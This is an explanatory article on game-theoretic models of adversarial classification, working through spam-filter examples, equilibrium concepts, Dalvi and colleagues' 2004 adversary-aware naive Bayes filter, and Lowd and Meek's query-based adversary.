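# Adversarial Learning as a Two-Player Game: From Adversarial Classification to Sequential, Bayesian and Bilevel Models

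## The parts of a game between a learner and an adversary

Adversarial learning is the part of machine learning that deals with predictive models somebody is trying to defeat. The standard example is the spam filter. An email provider uses past messages to train a classifier, a program that sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. Spammers then change their messages to get past it. Credit card fraud, malware and network intrusion follow much the same pattern. Since 2004, researchers have described these contests with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. One player, the learner, chooses the model, and another, the adversary, alters the data the model will receive. The published games differ mainly in who moves first and how much each player knows about the other.

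### Why a deployed classifier changes its own data

Most learning algorithms assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. With spam, this assumption fails quickly because spammers change their messages to get past each new filter. Biggio and Roli give an example in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. Spammers had been evading text filters by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail. In 2005 they began to put the whole message inside an attached image, where text filters couldn't read it. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images in random noise, much like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and designers moved on to classifiers that used visual features.

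Data also change for reasons unrelated to any classifier, as when people use buses and trains differently at weekends. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this intrinsic drift, and reserves the term performative drift for changes that the deployed model itself causes. A provider whose error rate is climbing cannot easily tell the two apart, because ordinary drift detectors register only that the distribution has changed. The paper proposes a test modelled on controlled experiments. For a while the operator classifies incoming items by an arbitrary pattern instead of by the model, flips the labels in the pattern at set intervals, and checks whether items of a given kind become more or less common when their label changes. In the paper's simulations, false alarms stayed between 0% and 20%. To use the method, however, a mail provider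 would have to misclassify some real mail on purpose. The main experiments also used feedback loops in which a prediction makes similar items more common, whereas evasion makes the items a filter catches less common.

The wider theory goes by the name of performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, set it out around a distribution map: D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of that model on a data point z, the learner wants the θ that minimises

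E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The problem is difficult because the model's parameters affect both the loss and the data. A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes the loss on the data it brings about, taking into account that a different model would bring about different data. A model is performatively stable if it minimizes the loss when the data it brought about is held fixed, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. In general, neither property implies the other.

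This can happen without an adversary. A navigation system that sends every driver down the same quick road makes that road slow, though no driver means any harm. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as one case among several. A game adds an explanation of the map, which is that the data change because somebody with aims and expenses changes them. A learner that knows those aims and expenses can work out how the data will change before it deploys anything.

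### Evasion and poisoning

An adversary can attack before or after training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack evasion when the adversary modifies the items that a trained model is about to classify. Poisoning is an attack on the training stage, for example by adding samples to the training data. In an early case that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on messages labelled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Older papers call an attack exploratory if the attacker can change only the data at test time, and causative if the attacker can also change the training data.

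From here on the adversary is an evader. The learner's training data are sound, and the trouble starts after deployment.

Retraining blurs this line. NIST gives the example of detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, so an attacker who shapes those data can teach the detector to overlook a later attack. Similarly, a spam filter that retrains every night learns from the evasive messages sent that day. A single-round game leaves out this effect of attacks on later training.

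### Players, strategies and costs

In the technical sense a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a cost to each player for every combination of strategies. (Economists usually write payoffs, which are costs with the sign reversed.) A typical pair of cost functions comes from Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The learner chooses the weights w of a model f. The adversary turns each past item xᵢ, whose true class is yᵢ, into a new item x′ᵢ. Their costs are

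- learner: Σ cᵢ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ · ½‖w‖²
- adversary: Σ kᵢ m(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + τ · (1/n) Σ ½‖φ(x′ᵢ) − φ(xᵢ)‖²

Here ℓ and m are the losses that the two players suffer from the model's prediction for an altered item, and cᵢ and kᵢ weight the items by importance. The learner's last term keeps the model simple. The adversary's last term is the transformation cost. The function φ turns an item into a list of numbers, and the cost grows with the distance between the altered item's numbers and the original's. For a spammer, this cost represents the effort of altering a message or the damage to a sales pitch that customers can no longer read. The weights ρ and τ set how heavily these last terms count. Each player's total cost depends on both players' choices, so the best w depends on what the adversary does.

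A much smaller game has the same parts. Suppose the learner can deploy a Word filter, which blocks messages containing known spam words, or a Broad filter, which weighs many features but also blocks some legitimate mail. The adversary can send Plain spam, or Disguised spam with the spam words misspelt. The costs are invented, and in each cell the learner's cost comes first and the adversary's second.

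| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| **Word** | 1, 5 | 6, 2 |
| **Broad** | 3, 4 | 4, 6 |

A player's best response is the action that minimizes its loss, given the other player's action. The learner's best response is Word against Plain and Broad against Disguised. The adversary's best response is Disguised against Word and Plain against Broad.

These replies form a cycle, a small example of the arms race. A learner that keeps retraining on the latest spam deploys Word, and the adversary responds with Disguised. The learner then switches to Broad, the adversary responds with Plain, and the learner returns to Word. If the adversary adapts at once, the learner's loss alternates between 6 and 3, averaging 4.5. Leaving Broad in place would have kept the loss at 3. In the terms of performative prediction, neither filter is stable, and Broad is the optimal one.

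A game is zero-sum when one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, and general-sum when each player's loss is defined separately. This game is general-sum, since under the Broad filter both players do better with Plain spam than with Disguised. Brückner and Scheffer think real conflicts are more like this, because a fraudster wants money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of a provider's wish to catch spam without losing good mail.

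### What the learner pays when the rules change

Start with simultaneous play, in which neither player sees the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Because the best responses run in a circle, no pair of single actions qualifies, and the players have to randomise. Let the learner pick Word with probability p. The adversary then expects to pay

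- 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p for Plain
- 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p for Disguised

and it will mix the two only if they cost the same, which happens at p = 2/5. If the adversary sends Plain with probability q, the learner expects 6 − 5q from Word and 4 − q from Broad. These are equal at q = 1/2, where the learner pays 3.5 and the adversary 4.4. Oddly, each player's odds come out of the other player's costs.

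Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions that must hold before a learner should rely on such an equilibrium. The adversary must be rational and play its own part of the equilibrium. The equilibrium must be unique, since strategies from two different equilibria may combine badly. The adversary must also know nothing about the chosen model when it prepares its data, a condition that fails as soon as a spammer can send test messages to the filter. A learner that wrongly relies on the equilibrium can suffer a large loss. For example, a learner that plays Word with probability 2/5 has an expected loss of 4.8 against a spammer who always disguises.

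A cautious learner can ignore the adversary's losses and choose the minimax strategy, the one whose worst-case loss is smallest. The learner can lose up to 6 with Word and up to 4 with Broad, so it chooses Broad. Randomising does not help, because Disguised is the worse case under either filter, and choosing Word with probability p therefore gives a worst-case loss of 4 + 2p. Broad guarantees a loss of at most 4 against any adversary. That bound is too pessimistic for this adversary, which sends Plain when it expects Broad, giving the learner a loss of 3.

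If the adversary's costs were the learner's with the sign reversed, the game would be zero-sum. The adversary would then disguise its spam whatever the filter, and the learner's cost would be 4 under every order of play. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) traces the general result to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a two-player zero-sum game where players may randomise, moving first neither helps nor hurts. Who moves first is a serious modelling question only when the two players' interests are not exactly opposed.

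In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it before acting. Such games lead to bilevel programmes, which are optimisation problems with a second optimisation problem among their constraints. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) makes the learner the leader because an email filter is already in place when a spammer starts rewriting messages. A learner that must commit to one filter considers how the spammer would respond to each. The spammer would respond to Word with Disguised spam, giving the learner a loss of 6, and to Broad with Plain spam, giving a loss of 3, so the learner commits to Broad.

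When the adversary leads, again with a single action, the learner responds to Plain with the Word filter and to Disguised with Broad. The adversary would lose 5 in the first case and 6 in the second, so it chooses Plain, and the learner loses only 1. The adversary loses more than the 4.4 it expects to lose in simultaneous play. Conitzer illustrates the same effect with a player who announces Rock before a game of Rock-Paper-Scissors.

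The leader may also commit to probabilities over its actions instead of a single action. The adversary then knows how often each filter runs but not which one will judge a given message. Conitzer points out that the draw must stay secret. If spammers could see which filter was running, they would respond to each one separately, and the learner would lose 6 when Word runs and 3 when Broad runs. When the draw is hidden and Word runs with probability p, the adversary compares its losses, 4 + p for Plain and 6 − 4p for the alternative. It sends Plain as long as p is below 2/5, and the learner loses 3 − 2p, which is 2.22 at p = 0.39. As p rises to 2/5, the learner's loss approaches 2.2, well below its loss under any other rule in which it moves first or simultaneously.

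At p = 2/5 the adversary is indifferent between its two options, but the learner's expected loss is 2.2 if the adversary sends Plain and 4.8 if it disguises. The optimistic assumption is that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one best for the leader, and the pessimistic assumption is that it picks the worst. The corresponding solutions are also called strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria. Under the optimistic assumption, the learner plays 2/5 and has a loss of 2.2. Under the pessimistic assumption, the learner has no best mix, because for any p below 2/5 there is a slightly better one. In the Nash equilibrium, the learner also plays 2/5, but the adversary chooses each option half the time, so the learner's loss is 3.5, halfway between 2.2 and 4.8.

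This happens with other payoffs too. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best optimistic commitment is unique and takes one of two forms. Either it is a single action, and the follower has no other reply that is equally good for itself but worse for the leader, or it is a mix of actions, and the follower does have such a reply. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir had already shown that in almost all games the leader can still get as close as it likes to the optimistic value by moving its commitment slightly away from the tie, and many researchers took this as a justification for the optimistic assumption.

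The follower then has only a weak incentive to choose Plain. At p = 0.39, the adversary's cost is 4.39 for Plain and 4.44 for Disguised. If a spammer ignores that difference of 0.05 and chooses Disguised, the learner's cost rises from 2.22 to 4.78. Lowering p to 0.3 widens the difference to 0.5 and raises the learner's cost by only 0.18, which seems worthwhile if the learner is not quite sure of the adversary's costs. Bulinski and colleagues likewise advise leaders in this position to use methods that allow for slightly imperfect replies.

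### When the learner is unsure whom it faces

So far both players have had complete information, meaning that each knows the other's options and cost function. A Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and 1968, drops this assumption. Each player's costs depend on its type. A player knows its own type, but the other player has only a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible type.

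Suppose some spammers are skilled at disguise. Their costs, in the order Word/Plain, Word/Disguised, Broad/Plain, Broad/Disguised, are 5, 1, 4, 3, against 5, 2, 4, 6 for the ordinary type. Disguised is cheaper for them under both filters, so they always disguise. The learner's own costs stay as they were. Let s be the probability that the adversary is skilled, and let the learner commit first to a mix with p below 2/5, so that the ordinary type still sends Plain. The learner expects to pay

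(1 − s)(3 − 2p) + s(4 + 2p) = 3 + s − 2p(1 − 2s).

When s is below 1/2, the learner's loss falls as p rises, and the best plan is still to keep p just under 2/5. If one spammer in four is skilled, this plan gives a loss close to 2.85. When s is above 1/2, any use of Word increases the loss, so the learner should always run Broad, for a loss of 3 + s. Setting p above 2/5 is never best, because both types of spammer then disguise their messages and the loss exceeds 4.8.

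The prior also determines how much the learner gains by moving first. In simultaneous play, the learner's loss is 3.5 for any s up to 1/2, because the ordinary type sends enough Plain spam to keep Plain's overall share at one half. Above 1/2, the ordinary type can no longer send enough, so the learner runs Broad and its loss is 3 + s, the same as when it moves first. The advantage of moving first therefore shrinks as skilled spammers become more common and disappears at s = 1/2.

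### Three kinds of knowledge

Papers on adversarial learning often say that a player "knows" the other, and they can mean quite different things by it.

One part of the game is what the adversary knows about the deployed model. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, and a grey-box attacker knows some. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit items and see how the model classifies them, though Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge, since someone attacking a malware detector at least knows what it is for. NIST reports that black-box methods can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, but real attackers may not use them. In a case NIST cites, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial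 phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Such a sample would not include attacks that fooled the detector outright, but the case is still a reason not to assume that adversaries compute exact best responses.

The adversary's knowledge of the learner's costs matters only when the adversary cannot see the model. A spammer who knows that the Broad filter is running compares 4 with 6 and sends Plain, regardless of how much the provider minds losing good mail. In simultaneous play, the same spammer has to predict the filter, which requires knowing the provider's costs.

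Another part of the game is what the learner knows about the adversary's costs. The threshold of 2/5 depends only on these costs. If disguise under the Word filter cost the adversary 3 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 1/2. A minimax learner does not need to know the costs, but its plan is more pessimistic as a result.

A player's knowledge of the model, the costs and the opponent's move can vary separately. A white-box attacker may know every parameter of the model but not what a false alarm costs the provider. In a simultaneous game with complete information, each player knows all the costs but cannot see the other's move before choosing their own.

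Game theorists often require the costs to be common knowledge, which means that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but believes that no other student knows. This is only mutual knowledge, and it becomes common knowledge when one student tells the whole class.

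A two-move game requires less than common knowledge, the endless chain in which each player knows what the other knows. The leader must know the follower's costs, and must know that the follower also knows them and acts on them. The follower only needs to observe the leader's move. Longer games require more layers of knowledge about what the other player knows. For a learner that moves first, the full chain therefore matters less than knowing the adversary's actual costs, which spammers, for example, do not disclose.

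## 2004: spam filtering as a game with costs on both sides

In the earliest of these models, each player knows the other's costs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues proposed it in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Spammers had learned to get past naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter, and engineers were rebuilding their filters by hand after every new trick. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work and knew of no earlier systematic attempt. Existing algorithms for data that changes over time did not account for changes caused by the classifier itself.

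### Two utility functions

An item in the model is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an email, a feature might be whether the word "free" occurs in it. Legitimate messages come from a distribution P(x|−) and spam from a distribution P(x|+). The adversary can change a spam message x into A(x) but cannot change legitimate messages, so A(x) = x for those.

Dalvi and colleagues work with utilities, so here both players want a high number. Four quantities define the game:

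- Vᵢ is what the learner pays to measure feature i.
- U_C(said, true) is the learner's utility when the filter assigns one class and the item belongs to another or the same one. (C stands for Classifier, their name for the learner.) U_C(+,−), for example, is the utility of blocking a legitimate message, and it is negative.
- Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) is what the adversary pays to change feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. The sum over all features is the transformation cost W(x, x′).
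- U_A(said, true) is the adversary's utility from the filter's decision. It is positive for delivered spam and zero for all legitimate mail.

Each player maximises an average over all items:

- learner: Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]
- adversary: Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here y is the item's true class, C(A(x)) is the class the filter assigns to the item as it arrives, and the sum of Vᵢ covers only the features that the learner chooses to measure. Measuring features takes almost no effort in spam filtering. In counter-terrorism, another application Dalvi and colleagues had in mind, it can require many staff and intrude on people's privacy, so a learner might well leave some features out.

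Because of the transformation cost, the adversary leaves a message alone when disguising it would cost more than delivery is worth.

### Setting Nash equilibrium aside

Dalvi and colleagues decided against looking for a Nash equilibrium, the obvious next step with two players and two utility functions, partly because the learner has so many strategies. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier can label each of them either way, so the learner has 2^(2ⁿ) classifiers to choose from. Five features already allow about 4.3 billion classifiers, and six allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The best general algorithms they knew of for finding an equilibrium could take time exponential in the number of strategies.

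Their other objection, which faster computers would not remove, was that it is highly unrealistic to expect spammers to play optimally. They wrote that standard game theory gives no guidance against an opponent who plays badly.

The paper states one existence theorem, for a game in which changing a given x into a given x′ either costs the adversary one unit or is impossible. This game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of possible instances. The algorithm has limited practical use because it needs the exact probability of every instance, and 50 yes-or-no features give about 10¹⁵ of them. The paper omits the proof for lack of space and leaves the general case open.

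The two utility functions make the game general-sum. When the filter blocks a legitimate message, the learner loses and the adversary gains nothing, and when the adversary spends money on a disguise, the learner doesn't receive it. Some later accounts get the model wrong, including *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019), which lists it among zero-sum games and states that both players use a Nash equilibrium strategy.

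The zero-sum label does fit in a weaker sense. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found that a related game with separate payoffs is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, meaning that the players' best responses are the same in both. A similar argument works for the 2004 game if measurement is free. False alarms then depend only on the filter, and transformation costs depend only on the adversary's changes. Neither amount affects the other player's choice, so the players' choices interact only through whether each spam message gets through, where their interests are opposed. This equivalence holds for simultaneous play, and a learner that commits first may do better than the zero-sum version suggests.

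### The adversary's cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues model events in the order they think they really happen, rather than solving for an equilibrium. The learner deploys a filter that does not account for an adversary, the adversary works out its best response, and the learner then works out its best response to that.

The initial filter is naive Bayes, which treats features as independent of one another within each class. This assumption is usually false, but it makes the logarithm of the odds of spam a simple sum:

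log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)]

Each word in a message pushes the total up or down by a fixed amount. The filter blocks the message when blocking has the higher expected utility, which happens when the odds exceed

[U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] / [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)].

In the paper's experiments, the learner gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a missed spam message. If it loses 10 for blocking a legitimate message, it blocks mail only when the odds of spam are at least 11/2, a probability of about 85%. If it loses 1,000, the threshold rises to odds of 500.5, a probability of about 99.8%.

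A message's gap is the amount by which its log odds exceed the log of the threshold. Naive Bayes blocks every message with a positive gap, so the adversary must reduce the gap to zero or below. Finding the lowest-cost changes that do this is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables take only whole-number values. Each possible change has a variable that equals 1 if the adversary makes the change and 0 if not. The gains of the chosen changes must add up to at least the gap, and no feature can take two new values at once.

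Suppose a spam message has a gap of 3.0 and each character the adversary adds costs 0.1. One available 12-character word has a gain of 3.0, meaning that it lowers the log odds by that amount, so adding it would close the gap at a cost of 1.2. Two other words, with 4 and 5 characters, have gains of 1.6 and 1.5. Together they gain 3.1 at a cost of only 0.9, so the adversary adds them instead. If every word had the same cost regardless of length, the adversary would choose the long word, and in general would only need to add words in decreasing order of gain.

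When costs differ, no such shortcut works in general. The problem is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the best set of items under a weight limit, and no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore round the log odds to whole units and use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. In units of 0.1, the adversary above needs 30 units. Suppose the program considers the five-character word last. If the adversary leaves it out, the other two words must supply all 30 units, at a minimum cost of 1.2. If the adversary adds it for 0.5, the other words need to supply only 15 units, which the four-character word does for 0.4, giving a lower total of 0.9. The program solves each smaller problem by making the same comparison for the word before, and stores the result to avoid repeating calculations. Finer rounding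 can make the answer as precise as needed, but the program then takes longer to run.

The adversary then compares the cost with the benefit. In the experiments it gains 20 from each delivered spam message, so a disguise that costs 0.9 is well worth it. Some messages would cost too much to disguise. In the example, the best word closes the gap by 4.0 per unit of cost, so a total cost of 20 can never close a gap above 80. The program can check for this quickly and skip such messages without searching for a disguise.

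### The learner's reply

The adversary's changes affect only one of the probabilities in the filter. Legitimate mail arrives as before, and spam makes up the same share of the total. What changes is P(x′|+), the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′. The learner replaces it with

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The learner adds up the original probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the adversary would leave it unchanged.

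An invented example shows the effect. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and x is a plain sales pitch that makes up 8% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail. The odds that x is spam are 16 to 1, above the threshold of 5.5, so naive Bayes blocks it. Let x′ be the same pitch with the word "syntax" added. It makes up 0.1% of original spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so naive Bayes delivers it. But if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for x, the adversary will send x′ instead of x, and x′ will make up 8.1% of spam. The odds become 8.1 to 1, and the learner should block x′.

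By contrast, the learner should deliver any message that looks like x, the plain sales pitch. No spammer in the model would still send x undisguised, so P_A(x|+) is zero and receiving x is evidence that the sender is honest.

To decide on a message, the learner compares two expected utilities, leaving out a common factor that does not affect the comparison:

- blocking: P(+) P_A(x′|+) · U_C(+,+) + P(−) P(x′|−) · U_C(+,−)
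- delivering: P(+) P_A(x′|+) · U_C(−,+) + P(−) P(x′|−) · U_C(−,−)

The paper's printed Algorithm 3 has U_C(−,+) where the first line above has U_C(+,−). This looks like a slip, since it would give a blocked legitimate message the utility of a missed spam message. Equation 4, which defines expected utility, gives the version above.

The hard part is finding every x that the adversary would turn into x′. The learner can't check all possible messages, but it can narrow the search because an adversary that minimises its costs never adds a word it doesn't need. Removing any one added word from a disguised message must therefore make naive Bayes block it again. In the worked case, the two added words bring the gap from 3.0 to −0.1. Without the first word the gap would be 1.5, and without the second it would be 1.4, so both words are suspect. A message with a gap of −5.0 would still get through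 if either word were removed, so the learner has no reason to suspect them.

Dalvi and colleagues also prove that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for x, it is the lowest-cost disguise for every message partway between the two. Otherwise the adversary could have gone from x to that intermediate message and then to a lower-cost disguise. The learner can therefore test each possible change separately and discard those that fail, since no combination containing them can succeed. If six words in a 50-word message survive this test, 63 combinations remain, compared with about 10¹⁵ at the start.

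The learner may not need even those 63. Adding up only the single-word changes gives a lower bound on the probability of disguised spam, and if blocking is the better choice at that bound, the learner can block. Dalvi and colleagues report that using the lower bound alone worked well in their experiments.

### Five assumptions

The derivation rests on five assumptions.

1. Both players know all the relevant parameters, including each other's costs and utilities, the features that the naive Bayes filter measures and the probabilities it has learned.
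2. The adversary believes that the learner is unaware of it, and so believes it faces plain naive Bayes.
3. The learner assumes that the adversary plays its optimal strategy against plain naive Bayes.
4. The adversary has not tampered with the training data.
5. Every real change costs the adversary something, and changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it by way of a third value.

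Dalvi and colleagues need the fifth assumption for the argument about halfway points. Under the fourth, the attack counts as evasion in the sense used here, but Dasgupta and Collins classify it as an attack on the training data, and Dritsoula and colleagues group it with poisoning.

The first three assumptions together make the game lopsided. The adversary knows every parameter of the naive Bayes model but is wrong about the filter that will classify its messages, while the learner predicts exactly what the mistaken adversary will do. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the 2004 approach as the first two steps of best-response dynamics, in which players take turns responding to each other's latest move. In the small game of the Word and Broad filters, this would mean stopping as soon as the learner has switched to Broad.

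Later writers mostly objected to the first assumption, since real spammers lack perfect knowledge of a filter. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it unlikely to hold in practice, though they expected each player to be able to roughly guess the other's parameters. They left to future work the problem of imprecisely known costs, which researchers had already studied for ordinary classifiers. The second assumption matters just as much for judging the results, because it determines which attacks the filter faces.

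### Tests on two collections of mail

The main test collection, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues had assembled it in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* from a moderated mailing list for linguists and from spam that Androutsopoulos had received. They note that the legitimate messages are more topic-specific than most people's mail. This probably makes adding words an unusually effective attack, because any specialist term from linguistics strongly suggests that a message is legitimate. The other collection, Email-Data, has 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages.

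Dalvi and colleagues gave the adversary three ways of altering its spam:

- It could add words at a cost of 1 each. With a gain of 20 per delivered message, it could afford up to 20 words.
- It could add words at a cost of 0.1 per character, which allowed 200 characters.
- It could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, at a cost of 1 each. This stands for a spammer who wants to keep the meaning of the message, for instance by calling a product cheap without using the word "free".

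They set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, 100 and 1,000. Androutsopoulos and colleagues explain that such figures can differ widely because they depend on what happens to suspected spam. If the provider deletes it, losing a legitimate message is unacceptable to most users, and earlier researchers had treated that loss as being as bad as missing 999 spam messages. If the provider returns the message and asks the sender to send it again to a private address, a ratio of 9 seems reasonable. If the filter only flags suspicious mail, flagging a legitimate message is about as bad as missing a spam message.

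The table below shows the results for Ling-Spam. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 481 spam messages the filter missed, and the second is how many of the 2,412 legitimate messages it blocked.

| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94, 2 | 124, 1 | 165, 1 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481, 2 | 481, 1 | 481, 1 |
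| Adversary-aware, added words | 93, 0 | 123, 0 | 164, 0 |
| Naive Bayes, words priced by length | 477, 2 | 477, 1 | 477, 1 |
| Adversary-aware, words priced by length | 94, 0 | 124, 0 | 165, 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408, 2 | 413, 1 | 414, 1 |
| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164, 1 | 196, 0 | 229, 0 |

With a penalty of 10, adding words to spam raises the number of spam messages that naive Bayes misses from 94 to all 481. The provider would then do slightly better without a filter. Delivering everything gives an average utility of about 0.67 per message on this collection, while the filter gives 0.66 because it still blocks two legitimate messages.

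The adversary-aware filter missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the 94 naive Bayes misses when nobody attacks. This is roughly what one would expect from the model, because the adversary had no reason to alter the 94 messages that already got through. It disguised the other 387, and the learner caught them because it could compute each disguise. The new filter did worse against the synonym attack, missing 164 messages, even though that attack was the least effective of the three against naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

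On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero, while the adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to simulate changes in mail not caused by an adversary. Both did only slightly worse than when trained on Email-Data. Speed was not an obstacle. Most calculations took less than 5 milliseconds per message, although the adversary needed about 500 when its cost was counted per character.

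More surprisingly, the attack helped the learner classify legitimate mail. Naive Bayes blocked one or two legitimate messages at each penalty, while the adversary-aware filter blocked none, apart from one message in the synonym test. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the effect seen above with the plain sales pitch. Spammers now rarely send unaltered spam, so the filter can let through a legitimate message that happens to resemble it.

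One or two messages out of 2,412 is weak evidence, and the penalties magnify the difference. With a penalty of 1,000, the counts in the table give an average utility of 0.54 for naive Bayes on untampered mail and 0.89 for the adversary-aware filter under the added-words attack. Nearly all of that difference comes from a single legitimate message. But in *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) found that a different adversary-aware filter also blocked significantly less legitimate mail than naive Bayes, and they give much the same explanation. They tested it on 4,601 emails over 100 random splits, with an adversary who could add at most one word.

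In all these experiments, Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter against the adversary they had designed it for. The simulated spammer attacked plain naive Bayes, with exactly the costs that the learner assumed, and never responded to the new filter. The results therefore show that the learner can undo an attack it has predicted correctly, but not how well the filter would work against a spammer who behaves differently.

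The formula for P_A suggests that the adversary-aware filter could do very badly against unaltered spam. Under the added-words attack with a penalty of 10, the adversary found an affordable disguise for each of the 387 spam messages that naive Bayes had been blocking. The learner therefore expects none of them to arrive in its original form. If the adversary-aware filter measures the same features as before, it will let all 387 through unaltered. A spammer who didn't bother to adapt, or who had worked out what the learner was doing, would get at least 80% of the spam through at no cost. A learner could guard against this by allowing for some chance that a spammer doesn't adapt, but the 2004 model doesn't include that possibility.

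### The repeated game

Dalvi and colleagues also tried a version of the game with many rounds. Their method for finding disguises works only against naive Bayes, which the learner no longer uses after the first round, so they have the adversary build a naive Bayes copy of the learner's filter. At the end of each round, the adversary trains a new copy on that round's messages and the actual filter's verdicts on them, then attacks this copy in the next round. The learner computes its adversary-aware response starting from the same copy. Dalvi and colleagues found that the copies performed about as well as the filters they imitated, and took this as justification for using them.

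They ran the game on Ling-Spam with added words. The adversary-aware filter did significantly better than naive Bayes in every round, with the largest improvement at a penalty of 1,000. But the players never settled into an equilibrium, and the learner's utility alternated between two values.

This happens because the words that look innocent change from round to round. Suppose that "syntax" is one of the best words to add in the first round. Spammers add it to their messages and the learner catches many of them, so "syntax" is common in the spam used to train the next naive Bayes model. The word no longer helps, and in the second round spammers replace it with others, such as "phoneme". In that round's mail, "syntax" appears only in legitimate messages, so once the model is retrained, it becomes a good word to add again, while "phoneme" has lost its value. Each group of words is useful every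 other round, and the learner's utility rises and falls as the groups alternate.

The copies also limit what the adversary can discover. A naive Bayes copy still treats typical spam words as signs of spam, so an adversary that studies only the copy would probably not find out that the real filter delivers plain spam. Li and Vorobeychik list the lack of an optimal response to the learner's improved filter among the gaps their work set out to fill. Dalvi and colleagues listed the problem first among their next steps. They wanted to find the adversary's best strategy against a learner that expects it, then the learner's best reply, and so on indefinitely. They called it a key open question how much of this could be solved analytically.

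## 2005 onwards: what an adversary can find out about a classifier

The spammer in the 2004 model knows every probability in the naive Bayes filter it attacks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic, since real adversaries have to learn about a filter through prior knowledge, observation and experiment. Lowd and Meek concentrated on experiment, and asked how many test messages a spammer would need to do nearly as well as one who knew everything about the filter.

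### What "learnable" means

Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. It knows which features the filter measures, and it can submit any message and see the verdict. Each such test is a query. The transformation cost of a message x is a(x), counted from the message the adversary would most like to send. If c(x) = 0 means that the filter c delivers x, the lowest cost at which anything gets through is

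MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all x with c(x) = 0.

MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. A fully informed adversary would pay exactly this much.

A family of classifiers is learnable, in Lowd and Meek's sense, if some method always finds a message at this minimal cost using a polynomial number of queries. With n features, the number of queries can grow like n² or n³, but it can't double with every added feature. For 50 yes-or-no features, n³ is 125,000, while there are about 10¹⁵ possible messages. If the method guarantees only a cost of at most k times the minimum, the family is k-learnable. The adversary needs only one good message, not an accurate picture of the whole filter. The definition puts no limit on the adversary's computing time.

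Some classifiers are not learnable. Suppose a filter delivers exactly two messages, the one the adversary already has and another it would much prefer. The filter blocks every other query, and each blocked query reveals almost nothing about where the second message is, so the adversary needs a lucky guess or an exponential search. But such a filter would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

The main results concern linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features and block a message when the total passes a threshold.

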